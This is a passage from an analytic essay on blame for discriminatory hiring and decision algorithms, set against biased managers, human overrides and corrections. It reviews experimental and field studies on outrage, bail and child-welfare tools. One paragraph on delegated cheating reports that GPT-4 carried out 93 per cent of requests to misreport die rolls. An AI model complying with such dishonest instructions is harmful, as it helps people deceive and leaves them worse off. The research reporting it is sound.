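Suppose someone rushes to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call, yet sincerely says that old people are as good with computers as anyone else. The helper may unconsciously believe otherwise. But Johnson thinks the helper's mind could also work like the program, inferring that Jan needs help from Jan's age and from similar people the helper has met. In that case, nothing in the helper's mind represents the stereotype as a rule. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit".

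Her argument shows that this is possible, but not how common it is. It also doesn't show that the people responsible for a model and the person with the bias are equally to blame. But it does make "nobody wrote a rule" look like a weak excuse. If that alone made the employer with the learned model blameless, it would also make the manager with an implicit bias blameless.

Philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible for biases they don't know they have. As Holroyd and colleagues present the debate, Jennifer Saul argues that nobody should be blamed for a bias they are completely unaware of and have only because they live in a sexist culture. She adds that people can't get rid of such a bias as soon as they learn about it, but she would blame them for doing nothing once they know that they are probably biased. Levy excuses biased actions as well as the biases behind them. He argues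 that the person isn't suitably aware of what she is doing and can't control it by reflection. He also argues that the action doesn't reflect who she is, because her bias doesn't respond to evidence as her other attitudes do. Brownstein replies that a pattern of biased behaviour can show what someone cares about, even if she also cares about equality.

Holroyd questions whether blame requires the kind of control Levy has in mind. People who can't stop procrastinating by willpower can still rearrange their offices, and a selector can similarly use a checklist of agreed criteria. In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, Holroyd notes that even if nobody is to blame for having such biases, people may be to blame for not taking precautions such as removing names from CVs. In *Implicit Bias, Moods, and Moral Responsibility*, Madva thinks people are often partly aware of their biases, as they are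 of their moods, and therefore partly responsible for them.

Levy's argument would probably excuse the second employer less than the manager. The penalty for "netball" was never one of the employer's attitudes, so it isn't evidence of how he regards women. But he consciously decided to use the model and had time to think about it. Levy's argument excuses people for what happens outside their awareness and control, which doesn't include a deliberate decision to skip a test. Similarly, on Saul's view, the employer isn't to blame for what the old selectors preferred, but he is to blame if he knew the risk and did nothing.

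The model also differs from a manager in ways that further weaken his excuse. He or his vendor can test it with altered CVs, which is hard to do with a manager. They can give an exact copy to an outside examiner without disturbing real applications. If they find a bias, they can retrain the model. For people, Holroyd and colleagues report that few studies show lasting changes in implicit biases, and that trying to suppress a bias can make it rebound.

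Retraining may not remove the bias, because the model may pick up other proxies, and Johnson warns that discouraging the use of proxies may make it less accurate. Even so, the people behind a model usually have more control over it than anyone has over their own mind. They also chose its training data, while nobody chooses the culture they grow up in. If a manager is to blame for failing to guard against a bias he probably has, a vendor who sells an untested hiring model is at least as much to blame.

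### Masking and the case for equal blame

So far the second employer has been careless at worst. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes deliberate discrimination through "masking", where someone chooses the data or features so that the result looks like something the model learned by itself. An employer who wants fewer women could train the model on the decisions of a selector he knows is sexist, define a good employee as one who has never taken long leave, or omit the test on which women do best.

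When someone uses data mining to hide deliberate discrimination, *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* treats it as a tool of conscious prejudice, not the source of the discrimination. That seems right. A person who hides his aim has the same knowledge and control as someone who writes a rule that marks women down, and he also deceives people, so he is if anything more to blame. But his intent is hard to prove. Two firms may train identical models on identical files, one because the files were convenient and the other because its owner knew how they were biased, and testing the models can't show which firm meant to discriminate.

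If we judge learned bias more leniently than a written rule with the same effect, anyone who wants to discriminate has a reason to use a model. Suppose the fine is £100,000 for a written rule and £20,000 for a learned bias, and investigators catch half of the rules but only a fifth of the biased models. On average, the rule then costs a dishonest employer £50,000 and the model costs £4,000. Leniency also rewards employers who don't intend to discriminate but would rather not know what their models do. On this argument from incentives, we should treat all three origins of bias alike.

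Equal blame would treat a firm that tested its model carefully and missed something the same as one that rigged it. This would be unfair and would weaken firms' reason to test. Holroyd and colleagues say that blaming people may have good effects on them even when they don't deserve it, but is then much harder to justify. Equal fines wouldn't remove the incentive in the example either. At £100,000 each, the model would still cost the dishonest employer only £20,000 on average. To make it as costly as the rule, the fine for the model would have to be £250,000, which would be very hard on a firm that had made an innocent mistake.

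A better answer is to separate repair from blame. All three employers should owe the women the same repair, since the women lost the same interviews. Blame and fines can then depend on what each employer knew and intended, and how much care he took. To keep employers from benefiting from ignorance, the firm that used the model should have to explain its choice of data and show what tests it ran, and failing to test should itself count as a fault. A dishonest employer could still run the tests, keep tidy records and give a respectable business reason for his choice. But the records would also show any less biased models he had tested and rejected, and he would have to explain why he rejected them.

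## How people judge and use each kind of system: the experiments

If blame should depend on what an employer knew and intended, people who judge a biased model have to consider whoever chose it. Psychologists and economists have tested whether they do. In a typical experiment, some participants read about a biased decision by a person, others read about the same decision by a machine, and the researchers compare the two groups' reactions.

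### The algorithmic outrage deficit

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies about hiring in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the basic story, an audit finds that a software company called AeonTech hires almost no women, although many apply. The fault lies in the first stage of selection, which gives each application one to five stars and passes the best to a committee. Half the participants read that a human resources specialist systematically gave women fewer stars, and the other half read that "an unsupervised self-learning AI system" did.

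Participants rated their agreement with various statements from 0 to 100. These are the averages from five of the studies:

| What participants rated | Human selector | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Selector's prejudice (study 1) | 72 | 54 |
| Outrage at the discrimination (study 2) | 73 | 61 |
| Outrage at the company before learning of the discrimination (study 3) | 11 | 24 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards (study 3) | 60 | 65 |
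| Negative view of a company that hires few women (study 4) | 60 | 54 |
| Positive view of a company that hires many women (study 4) | 51 | 42 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination (study 8) | 67 | 49 |

Bigman and colleagues call the 12-point difference in the second study the algorithmic outrage deficit. Its effect size (the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers) is 0.42, which means that a random reader of the story about the specialist would be more outraged than a random reader of the other story about 62 per cent of the time. Participants also saw the specialist as more prejudiced, and the researchers found no significant difference in outrage after allowing for this.

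The first 240 participants in that study showed no significant difference, so the researchers recruited more, which can produce false positives. A false positive is unlikely here because the final result is strong and five further experiments on race, age and sex all found the deficit. Their effect sizes ranged from 0.80, in a small study of race, to 0.26, in a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British public. The British figure is probably the best guide to the deficit's general size.

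In the third study, participants disliked the company's use of an algorithm before they knew of any bias. News of the discrimination then raised their outrage by 41 points, compared with 49 for the company that used a specialist, but the final levels did not differ significantly between the two companies. Employers who hope that using a model will reduce public anger at them may find that people already dislike its use.

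The fourth study tested praise as well as blame. Each participant compared two companies, one that used an algorithm to select candidates and one that used a specialist. Both were among the worst 5 per cent of technology companies for hiring women, or both were among the best. The company with the algorithm got less blame for inequality but also less credit for equality, so participants were not simply lenient towards machines. However, the selectors in the "equality" story rated women higher than men, which some participants may have regarded as another bias.

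For the eighth study, the researchers recruited only men and told them that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under Title VII. Participants were less willing to hold the company liable if it had used the algorithm (effect size 0.61). They had also read that such a claim requires proof of discriminatory intent, and nothing in the story suggested that anyone at the company had intended the algorithm's bias, so an average willingness of 49 out of 100 to hold it liable in that case was fairly severe.

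### What people assume about the makers

The sixth study comes closest to asking whether people look past the algorithm. The 783 participants imagined that a selector at Amazon penalised any CV containing the word "women's". They rated their outrage from 1 to 7:

- When the selector was a man called Mr Davie, the average was 5.85.
- When it was a program and the story did not mention its makers, the average was 5.52.
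- When the program came from a firm known for its hostility to women, where 95 per cent of the programmers were men and men earned more, the average was 5.83.
- When it came from a firm founded by women, with equal pay and equal numbers of male and female programmers, the average was 4.96.

The deficit disappeared when participants had a reason to suspect the programmers. But participants were not told that the hostile firm's programmers had put the penalty in, or that the other firm's programmers had tried to keep it out. They may have been reacting to the firms' reputations, as Bigman and colleagues acknowledge.

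In the seventh study, describing the algorithm as human-like made participants see it as more prejudiced (60 versus 46), but their outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that people also forgive human-like machines more readily, which would have cancelled out any increase in outrage. They may be right, but the result still fits poorly with the theory that perceived prejudice drives outrage.

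Knowing more about AI did not remove the outrage deficit either. Among 155 technology workers in Norway, it was largest for those who said they knew most about AI. But the workers' views on whether the company should apologise, audit its hiring or try to hire more women did not differ significantly according to whether a model or a person had discriminated. A sample this small could miss a moderate difference, though the result fits the idea that people can feel less outrage at a model and still expect the company to do as much to put things right.

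### Written rules and learned models

Most of these comparisons are between a person and a self-learning system, so they provide little evidence on whether people judge a written rule differently from a learned model. Bigman and colleagues leave for future research how beliefs about the technical cause of a bias affect outrage.

They asked 183 people why a screening algorithm might have discriminated against women. Participants agreed about equally with three explanations: its makers had trained it to copy earlier decisions, to follow the programmers' views, or to make its own independent decisions. A reader who sees the word "algorithm" may therefore picture something close to a written rule. If so, the deficit could be larger for a bias that clearly came from the data.

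*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. Participants blamed an AI system's developers and users more when its explanation for a decision was plainly discriminatory, for example because it referred to race or gender, but they did not blame the machine itself more. This suggests that a deduction for being a woman would attract more blame to the people behind it than a penalty for "netball", whose connection with sex is easy to miss. The evidence is indirect, because the studies varied the explanation, not whether a person or a learning algorithm had chosen the criterion.

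### Harsher judgments of machines

Experiments on loans produced the opposite pattern. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, with a prediction of whether each would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. In the biased version, the predictions were wrong about all four women who had repaid their loans and correct about every man. The unbiased version also had four wrong predictions, but they were about two men and two women.

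Overall, participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (effect size 0.33), although their predictions were identical. A first mistake that was part of the biased pattern lowered the model's fairness ratings more than the analyst's, while an unbiased first mistake produced no significant difference between them. Two participants who had seen the biased analyst described the analyst as fair.

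The conflict with the outrage studies may come from what participants knew. Bigman and colleagues told participants that women had received lower ratings because of the selector, then asked how angry they were. Mok and colleagues left participants to notice the pattern themselves and asked about the quality of the predictions. People may give a human the benefit of the doubt until somebody points out the discrimination, and then be angrier with the human than with a machine. If so, a manager's bias would be less likely to attract complaints than a model's, but would cause more outrage once exposed. To test this, an experiment would have to vary both what participants know and what they rate.

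César Hidalgo's more general explanation, in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* (2021), is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. He and his co-authors compared Americans' reactions to human and machine actions in the book *How Humans Judge Machines*, which draws on more than 80 randomised experiments, according to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022).

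Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the statistical model behind the principle. People judge a machine almost entirely by the harm it does, but they judge a person by the harm multiplied by the perceived intention. If harm and intention each run from 0 to 10, a person who does harm of 8 scores 8 with an intention of 1 and 72 with an intention of 9. A machine's score would be the same in both cases. This explains why people judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents. In cases of biased hiring and university admissions, where people readily suspect a human of bad intentions, Hidalgo found that participants rated human bias as slightly more harmful and less moral than machine bias.

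The principle is roughly right, but it doesn't exactly fit biased algorithms. In the sixth outrage study, participants were much more outraged by the program when it came from the hostile firm, even though it did the same thing whoever had made it. They seem to have cared about somebody's intentions even when judging a machine.

### Punishing people who rely on machines

People lose nothing by feeling outraged, so some researchers have used money to measure reactions instead. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved ten logic puzzles, then each chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's payment. The delegate was another participant in one group and an equally accurate algorithm in the other. The person affected could then add up to €4 to the chooser's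 earnings or take up to €4 away.

When the result was bad, people in the machine group gave choosers an average of €1.30 if the algorithm had failed and €0.85 if the choosers' own work had. In the human group, the corresponding amounts were €0.83 and €0.73, which is not a significant difference. So delegating seemed to protect choosers only if they delegated to a machine. But the evidence is weak, because the difference in the machine group was barely significant and the researchers tested each group separately, without testing whether the two differed. Choosers also did not take advantage of the protection, as 56 per cent delegated to the machine and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could easily be chance.

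In survey experiments about judges in the United States, following an algorithm's recommendation did not protect judges from blame. Respondents read about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In two samples, they blamed the judge slightly more if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided alone. In a third, there was no significant difference. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result, perhaps partly because they thought judges should rely on their own judgment.

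The more recent *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) also found that advice from a machine protected people from punishment no more than advice from a person did. Participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a charity got 40. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4, a language model. A separate group of 633 Americans could then give up as many as 20 of their own points to punish these participants, and each point given up took three from the person punished.

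Participants spent an average of 5.4 points punishing someone who had been selfish without any advice. They spent about 4.3 if the person had been advised to act selfishly, whether the advice came from a human or from GPT-4. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference between the two sources. Following selfish advice was therefore a partial excuse, but no better an excuse when the advice came from a machine. Participants even saw people who followed the machine's selfish advice as more responsible than people who followed a human's.

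A person kept the final decision in both the judge's case and this one, whereas the delegate's work determined the result in the puzzle experiment. If that difference explains the findings, a recruiter who picks from a model's ranking should expect about as much blame as one who works alone, and only an employer whose model rejects applicants without human review might be blamed less. This is an extrapolation, because none of the three experiments concerned discrimination.

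### Cheating by rule, by training data and by goal

The experiments so far concern how people judge others. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, looked at what people do when they give instructions to a machine themselves. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six instead of a one gained them five cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways. In the first study they had to use the machine, and in the second they could choose. The results were nearly the same in both:

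| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of training data | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of spelling out a lie. Somebody who picks training data or a goal can get the same result as somebody who writes a rule, but without having to state that a one should become a six. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the pattern, because a separate group could predict fairly accurately how a machine trained on each set of data would behave.

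The percentages are not fully comparable. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so random choice would give about 14 per cent honesty. With three sets of training data, it would give 33 per cent. Participants did not choose at random, however, and between a third and a half of those who used the dial cheated to the fullest extent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest people.

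For learned bias, the study supports the worry about masking, since an employer who would hesitate to write a deduction for women might be willing to choose training data with the same effect. It also gives some support to the argument from incentives, which assumes that people will exploit a less explicit method. But participants did not seek out such a method. In the second study, about half used the machine however they had to instruct it, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the instructions were vaguer.

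Cheating at dice also differs from discrimination. The participants gained money directly, took it from a research budget and knew what they were asking for. An employer may gain nothing from rejecting women, and the second employer doesn't know that his model rejects them. We therefore can't infer from the study how many biased models are biased on purpose. It suggests only that people who want a bad result find it easier to ask for it through training data than through a rule.

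A person who receives a dishonest instruction can also refuse it. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. In the dice task, human agents carried out 42 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. An explicit ban on misreporting the dice, added at the end of the instructions, reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. The models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The possibility of refusal still matters in hiring, because a manager who orders an assistant to remove women from a shortlist risks a refusal or a complaint that a scoring program could not make.

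### Whether these reactions are moral evidence

If people are less outraged by a biased model than by a biased manager, that might be because the manager has done something worse. On Arneson's account, a specialist who marks women down out of prejudice wrongs them in a way that a model cannot, and the extra outrage would be a response to that wrong. Bigman and colleagues do not call the lower outrage at the model irrational. Their fourth study gives some support to the view that the manager's act is worse, because participants who compared the two companies side by side, and could see that women had fared equally badly at both, still judged the one with the human selector more harshly.

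The deficit could instead be a mistake. People chose the training data, bought the model and decided whether to test it, and a reader who feels calmer because "the algorithm did it" may have forgotten them. The ratings of prejudice suggest that participants were at least not thinking very precisely. They gave the algorithm an average of 54 out of 100 on statements such as that it "dislikes women", which is far too high because an algorithm doesn't dislike anyone. They may have meant the programmers, but the story included no information about them. When a later story described the programmers' employer, outrage depended on the firm's reputation, even though the story contained no evidence of what the programmers had done.

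Feier and colleagues say that the punishments in their experiment may not be morally significant, since people can punish for reasons unrelated to ethics. They still think ethics needs such findings, because a duty is pointless if people can't carry it out and because people may exploit leniency they can predict. They doubt that the leniency in their study came from ethical reflection. Each participant judged only one kind of delegate, so nobody had to decide whether a machine's failure was a better excuse than a person's.

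Strong reactions can also mislead. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed uninvolved passengers. Feier and colleagues cite the philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld, who argues that wanting retribution does not justify retribution when a machine caused the harm. If we can't tell from people's anger who deserves punishment, we also can't conclude from a lack of anger that nobody does.

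These reactions seem to deserve some weight on the question of blame, provided that people keep them after learning who built the system, what those people knew and whether they tested it. They are weaker evidence that the decision itself was less wrong, because most of the questions were about anger and prejudice. They also come from bystanders, and Bigman and colleagues leave open how the women who lost the jobs would react. In an exploratory analysis of the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the difference among women was smaller and fell just short of significance.

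## Human overrides of individual decisions

The third employer's manager replaced ten women on a neutral shortlist with ten men. Each replacement was an override, a change to the output in a particular case. Of the three origins of bias, this one usually looks the most blameworthy. Whoever wrote the deduction for women never saw the applicants it affected, and the employer with the learned model didn't know that it penalised "netball". The manager saw a fair shortlist and made an effort to make it unfair when he could have left it alone.

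But a person who can change an output can also correct it. Suppose a recruiter at the second firm reads a rejected CV and sees that the applicant can do everything the job requires. She can invite the applicant without knowing about the penalty for "netball". She can also explain her decision to a colleague, who can argue with her reasons.

People sometimes notice a program's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk-scoring tool to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a while, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, presumably because it didn't fit what else they knew about the family.

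### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a judge decides whether a defendant must put up money to get out of jail before trial. Before June 2011, judges could see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. That month, a state law added a recommendation not to require money from anyone whose risk was low or moderate (a score below 14 on a scale from 0 to 24). Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change as a natural experiment covering 142,089 cases. High-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation, were the comparison group.

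The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4. Before the law, the two shares were about equal, at 31 and 30 per cent. If the recommendation alone had decided every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

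Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, not from individual judges reading "moderate risk" more harshly when the defendant was Black. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. When Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

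An invented example shows how this can produce a gap. Two judges in different counties each decide 1,000 cases in which the tool recommends no money bail. The first judge has 50 Black defendants and 950 white defendants, and follows the recommendation for 60 per cent of each group. The second has 300 Black defendants and 700 white defendants, and follows it for 40 per cent of each group. Together they set no money bail for 850 of 1,650 white defendants (52 per cent) and 150 of 350 Black defendants (43 per cent), although neither judge treats the two groups differently.

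Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges from criticism if someone they release commits a crime, and that judges may feel less protected in racially mixed places. The racial finding is somewhat uncertain. Rural and urban courts could also differ for other reasons, and the link with the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) still finds that the recommendation changed judges' decisions, but no longer includes the racial comparison among the results.

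### Accuracy and fairness in judges' overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. The law allows them to consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again before trial, which provides a clear standard for assessing their overrides.

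Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reach these judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone with a given score, so their cases show how such defendants tend to behave. The researchers used this to estimate how the tool would have performed if it had released as many people as each judge did. That way, a judge doesn't count as less accurate just for being more lenient than the tool.

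About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. About 10 per cent did better than the tool, so their overrides were improvements on average.

The more and less accurate judges overrode the tool about equally often and used the information available to it in similar ways. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the less accurate judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the more accurate ones to mental health, drug problems and money. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

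Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool did. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, so the less accurate ones were probably not trading accuracy for racial equality.

### Caseworkers in Allegheny County

Hotline workers in Allegheny County seem to have done better. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with better data from the county in an *Extended Analysis* of that paper. If the county had investigated exactly the children the tool rated high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9 per cent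 of the Black children and 50.0 per cent of the white children in the data. The workers, who could see the scores, chose to investigate 50.2 per cent and 43.1 per cent. Their discretion reduced the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1.

One child welfare worker's reasoning suggests how overrides can reduce racial disparities. The worker looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post by one of the researchers. A prison term ten years ago, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

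The tool-only policy is hypothetical, though. Before the county had the tool, workers investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. So by not following the tool, workers kept the county's decisions from becoming much less equal, but did not make them much more equal than before. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean less bias, because the two groups of children may not have been in equal danger. The researchers compared accuracy too, but the new data changed the overall result from a small advantage for the tool to a small one for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

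*Better Together* (2025) has a stronger design. It reports a field experiment in child protection that randomized, family by family, whether workers could see a tool's prediction. Access to the tool reduced harm to children and racial disparities, and workers spent more of their discussions on matters that complemented its inputs. This is good evidence that workers can use a tool well, but the experiment compares them with workers who had no tool, not with the tool alone.

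### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from the tools. The figures for Kentucky and Allegheny County can be set side by side:

| Racial gap | If the tool alone had decided | In the actual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: Black defendants less likely to avoid money bail | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Allegheny County: Black children more likely to face investigation | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |

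The gaps between groups were similar in size in the human decisions but very different in the tools' recommendations. Human discretion looks harmful when the tool's recommendations would have treated the groups roughly equally, and helpful when they would not have. We therefore can't call a set of overrides biased or corrective until we know what the system would have done without them.

The people also worked under different conditions. The mid-Atlantic judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything, so they had little chance to learn something the tool had missed. By contrast, the caseworker who discounted an old prison term was looking through the family's records. Kentucky's judges also have to win elections, so they have reason to care how a decision will look if it goes wrong.

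### Accepting a biased recommendation

The second employer might hope that a recruiter will catch his model's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how likely this is by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and indicated race through names and membership of affinity groups.

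HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral model. When the model moderately favoured either group, participants did too. When it was severely biased, they picked the candidates it favoured about 90 per cent of the time. In a press release reported by HR Dive, Wilson said that people accepted the bias "unless bias is obvious", but the 90 per cent figure suggests that even a severe bias was not obvious enough to stop them accepting it. The participants were not filling real vacancies, so working recruiters might take more care, or less if they have hundreds of CVs to read.

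Experience may help people notice a model's mistakes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced child-welfare workers made decisions that matched the risk scores more closely than did the decisions of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. If that is because newer workers rely on the score more, a firm whose recruiters have only worked with a model may have few people who can notice its mistakes.

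People also have reasons to accept a recommendation that are unrelated to its quality. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants missed court or were rearrested.

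Many employers nevertheless rely on human review. HCAMag cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said that they do not reject applicants without it. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring such review can be worse than not requiring it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies and concludes that they rely on people to catch errors that the evidence suggests people mostly miss. The promise of oversight makes a flawed tool seem safe to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Green would require agencies to justify using a tool at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool.

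The results from Allegheny County show that oversight is sometimes useful, but they don't refute Green, who asks for just this kind of evidence about a particular tool and the people using it. But such evidence takes years to collect. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably measure each judge's performance, so an agency that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would have trouble picking them.

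### Whether accepting a bias makes it one's own

If a recruiter at the second firm approves the model's shortlist of 50 men and 30 women, the decision becomes hers in the sense that a rejected applicant can fairly ask her to justify it. "The model ranked the others higher" is a poor answer unless she has some reason to trust the ranking.

She doesn't necessarily share the preference for men. As with the fourth employer, who knowingly kept a biased model, that depends on whether she would have accepted the same bias in favor of women. If she would have, her fault, if any, is that she didn't check. The participants in the CV experiment probably would have accepted a bias in either direction, since they followed the model whichever group it favored.

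Whether she should have checked depends partly on what she could see. If the model sends her eight names at a time, a typical batch contains five men and three women. A fair process would produce three women or fewer in about 36 per cent of such batches, so she can learn almost nothing from one batch. Her boss sees the full list of 80, and a fair process would produce a list with 30 women or fewer only about three times in 1,000, so he or she has much less excuse for missing the problem. She might still have noticed that a rejected woman was as good as an invited man, but only if her job allows her time to read the rejected CVs.

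Suppose she does notice, and approves the list anyway because changing it would mean an awkward conversation. Like the manager, she knows what the women will lose. Someone could argue that she is less to blame because she only let the model take interviews away from them, while he did it himself. That argument has some weight if the invitations go out automatically unless somebody stops them, but little if nothing happens until she signs, because her signature is then as necessary to the result as his swaps were. She may also deserve less blame because she doesn't want the women to lose, whereas he did.

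Employers can make this kind of acceptance more likely. If a firm requires a written reason for every override but not for approvals, a cautious recruiter will approve a list she has doubts about. Blaming people only for the outputs they change would have the same effect.

### Biased patterns that nobody intended

The manager is easy to condemn because he made all ten swaps together and wanted men. Suppose instead that he makes them over a year and gives a reason each time. One woman has a gap in her employment, another would have a long commute, and a colleague has recommended the man who replaces a third woman. Each reason is plausible, and he may sincerely believe all of them, but the women as a group still lose ten interviews.

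To judge him, we need to know about the people he kept. If 12 women and 12 men on the year's shortlists had gaps in their employment, and he removed nine of the women and one of the men, he was holding gaps against women in particular, even if he never realised it. If instead gaps were more common among women and he removed everyone who had one, he applied one standard to everybody, and the gap worked as a proxy for sex. Somebody who read only his explanations could not tell these cases apart, because the explanations don't mention the men he kept.

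Even this check would find nothing in the example of the two judges, since each treats Black and white defendants alike. That would not clear a judge who is strict with everyone because so many of the defendants are Black, much like the official in Alexander's example who closes the swimming pool to everyone when he sees Black people on their way. But a judge who has always been wary of releasing people, and happens to work in a city, has no such motive. We cannot tell from Albright's data which kind of judge is more common in Kentucky, and the defendants' loss is the same in either case.

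So a bias can come entirely from overrides without anyone intending it, and overriders may know less about the pattern they produce than an employer who has tested his model. Overrides can also reduce a bias without anyone intending it. GroupLens credits the Allegheny workers with reducing the racial gap "whether they acted intentionally or not". The worker who ignored the old prison term deserves credit for a sensible judgment about that family, but we don't know that race played a part in it.

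When no individual decision reveals the pattern, the people who can see all the decisions are best placed to find it. Kentucky judges see only their own cases, but one state agency manages pretrial data from all 120 counties. The agency could compare how often Black and white defendants with the same score have to pay, and tell the judges. A judge who then kept departing from the recommendation in the same way, without checking whether the reasons were good, could no longer claim to be unaware of the effect.

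## Deliberate correction of a biased model

An employer who finds a bias can override individual decisions, but he can also make a correction, a deliberate change to the whole system meant to alter its pattern of outputs. The simplest corrections look a lot like the biases they remove.

Suppose a firm's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and it learned from the ratings of managers who undervalued women. The firm asks independent assessors to rate a large sample of CVs with all signs of sex removed. The model agrees with the assessors about men but scores women five points too low. So the firm adds a line to the program that raises every woman's score by 5.

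The firm has one interview left. Anna should have 72 points, but the model gives her 67. It correctly gives Ben 70. With the new line, the firm invites Anna, who is better qualified, instead of Ben.

If the first employer's deduction for women is also five points, it differs from the new line only in its sign, and both lines name sex. Most people would condemn the deduction, and many of them would approve of the addition. If they are right, the form of the mechanism can't be what matters. The verdict depends on what women's scores would have been without the line:

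| Model's scores for women beforehand | After adding 5 | After deducting 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 too low | Accurate | 10 too low |
| Accurate | 5 too high | 5 too low |
| 5 too high | 10 too high | Accurate |

This doesn't prove that a rule's form doesn't matter. Someone could hold that naming sex always counts against a rule, but that accuracy outweighs it here. On that view, the firm should use an equally good correction that doesn't name sex if one is available.

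A better correction is often available, because an average can hide very different errors. Suppose 20 of 100 women mention netball and lose 25 points each, while the other 80 lose nothing. The average error is still five points. If the firm adds five points to every woman's score, the netball players' scores are still 20 points too low and the other women's are five points too high. Carla, who doesn't play netball and should have 67, gets 72 and beats Ben, who has good reason to complain. Removing the penalty for "netball" would help only the women it harmed.

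### The man who loses the interview

Ben might object even when the correction is exact. Adding five points to every woman's score has the same effect on the ranking as deducting five from every man's, so he can say that the firm counted his sex against him, which is normally direct discrimination. On the strictest view, any rule that names a protected trait wrongs the people it disadvantages, however good the reason. Ben didn't train the model or rate anybody, and he may ask why he should lose out because of the managers' prejudice.

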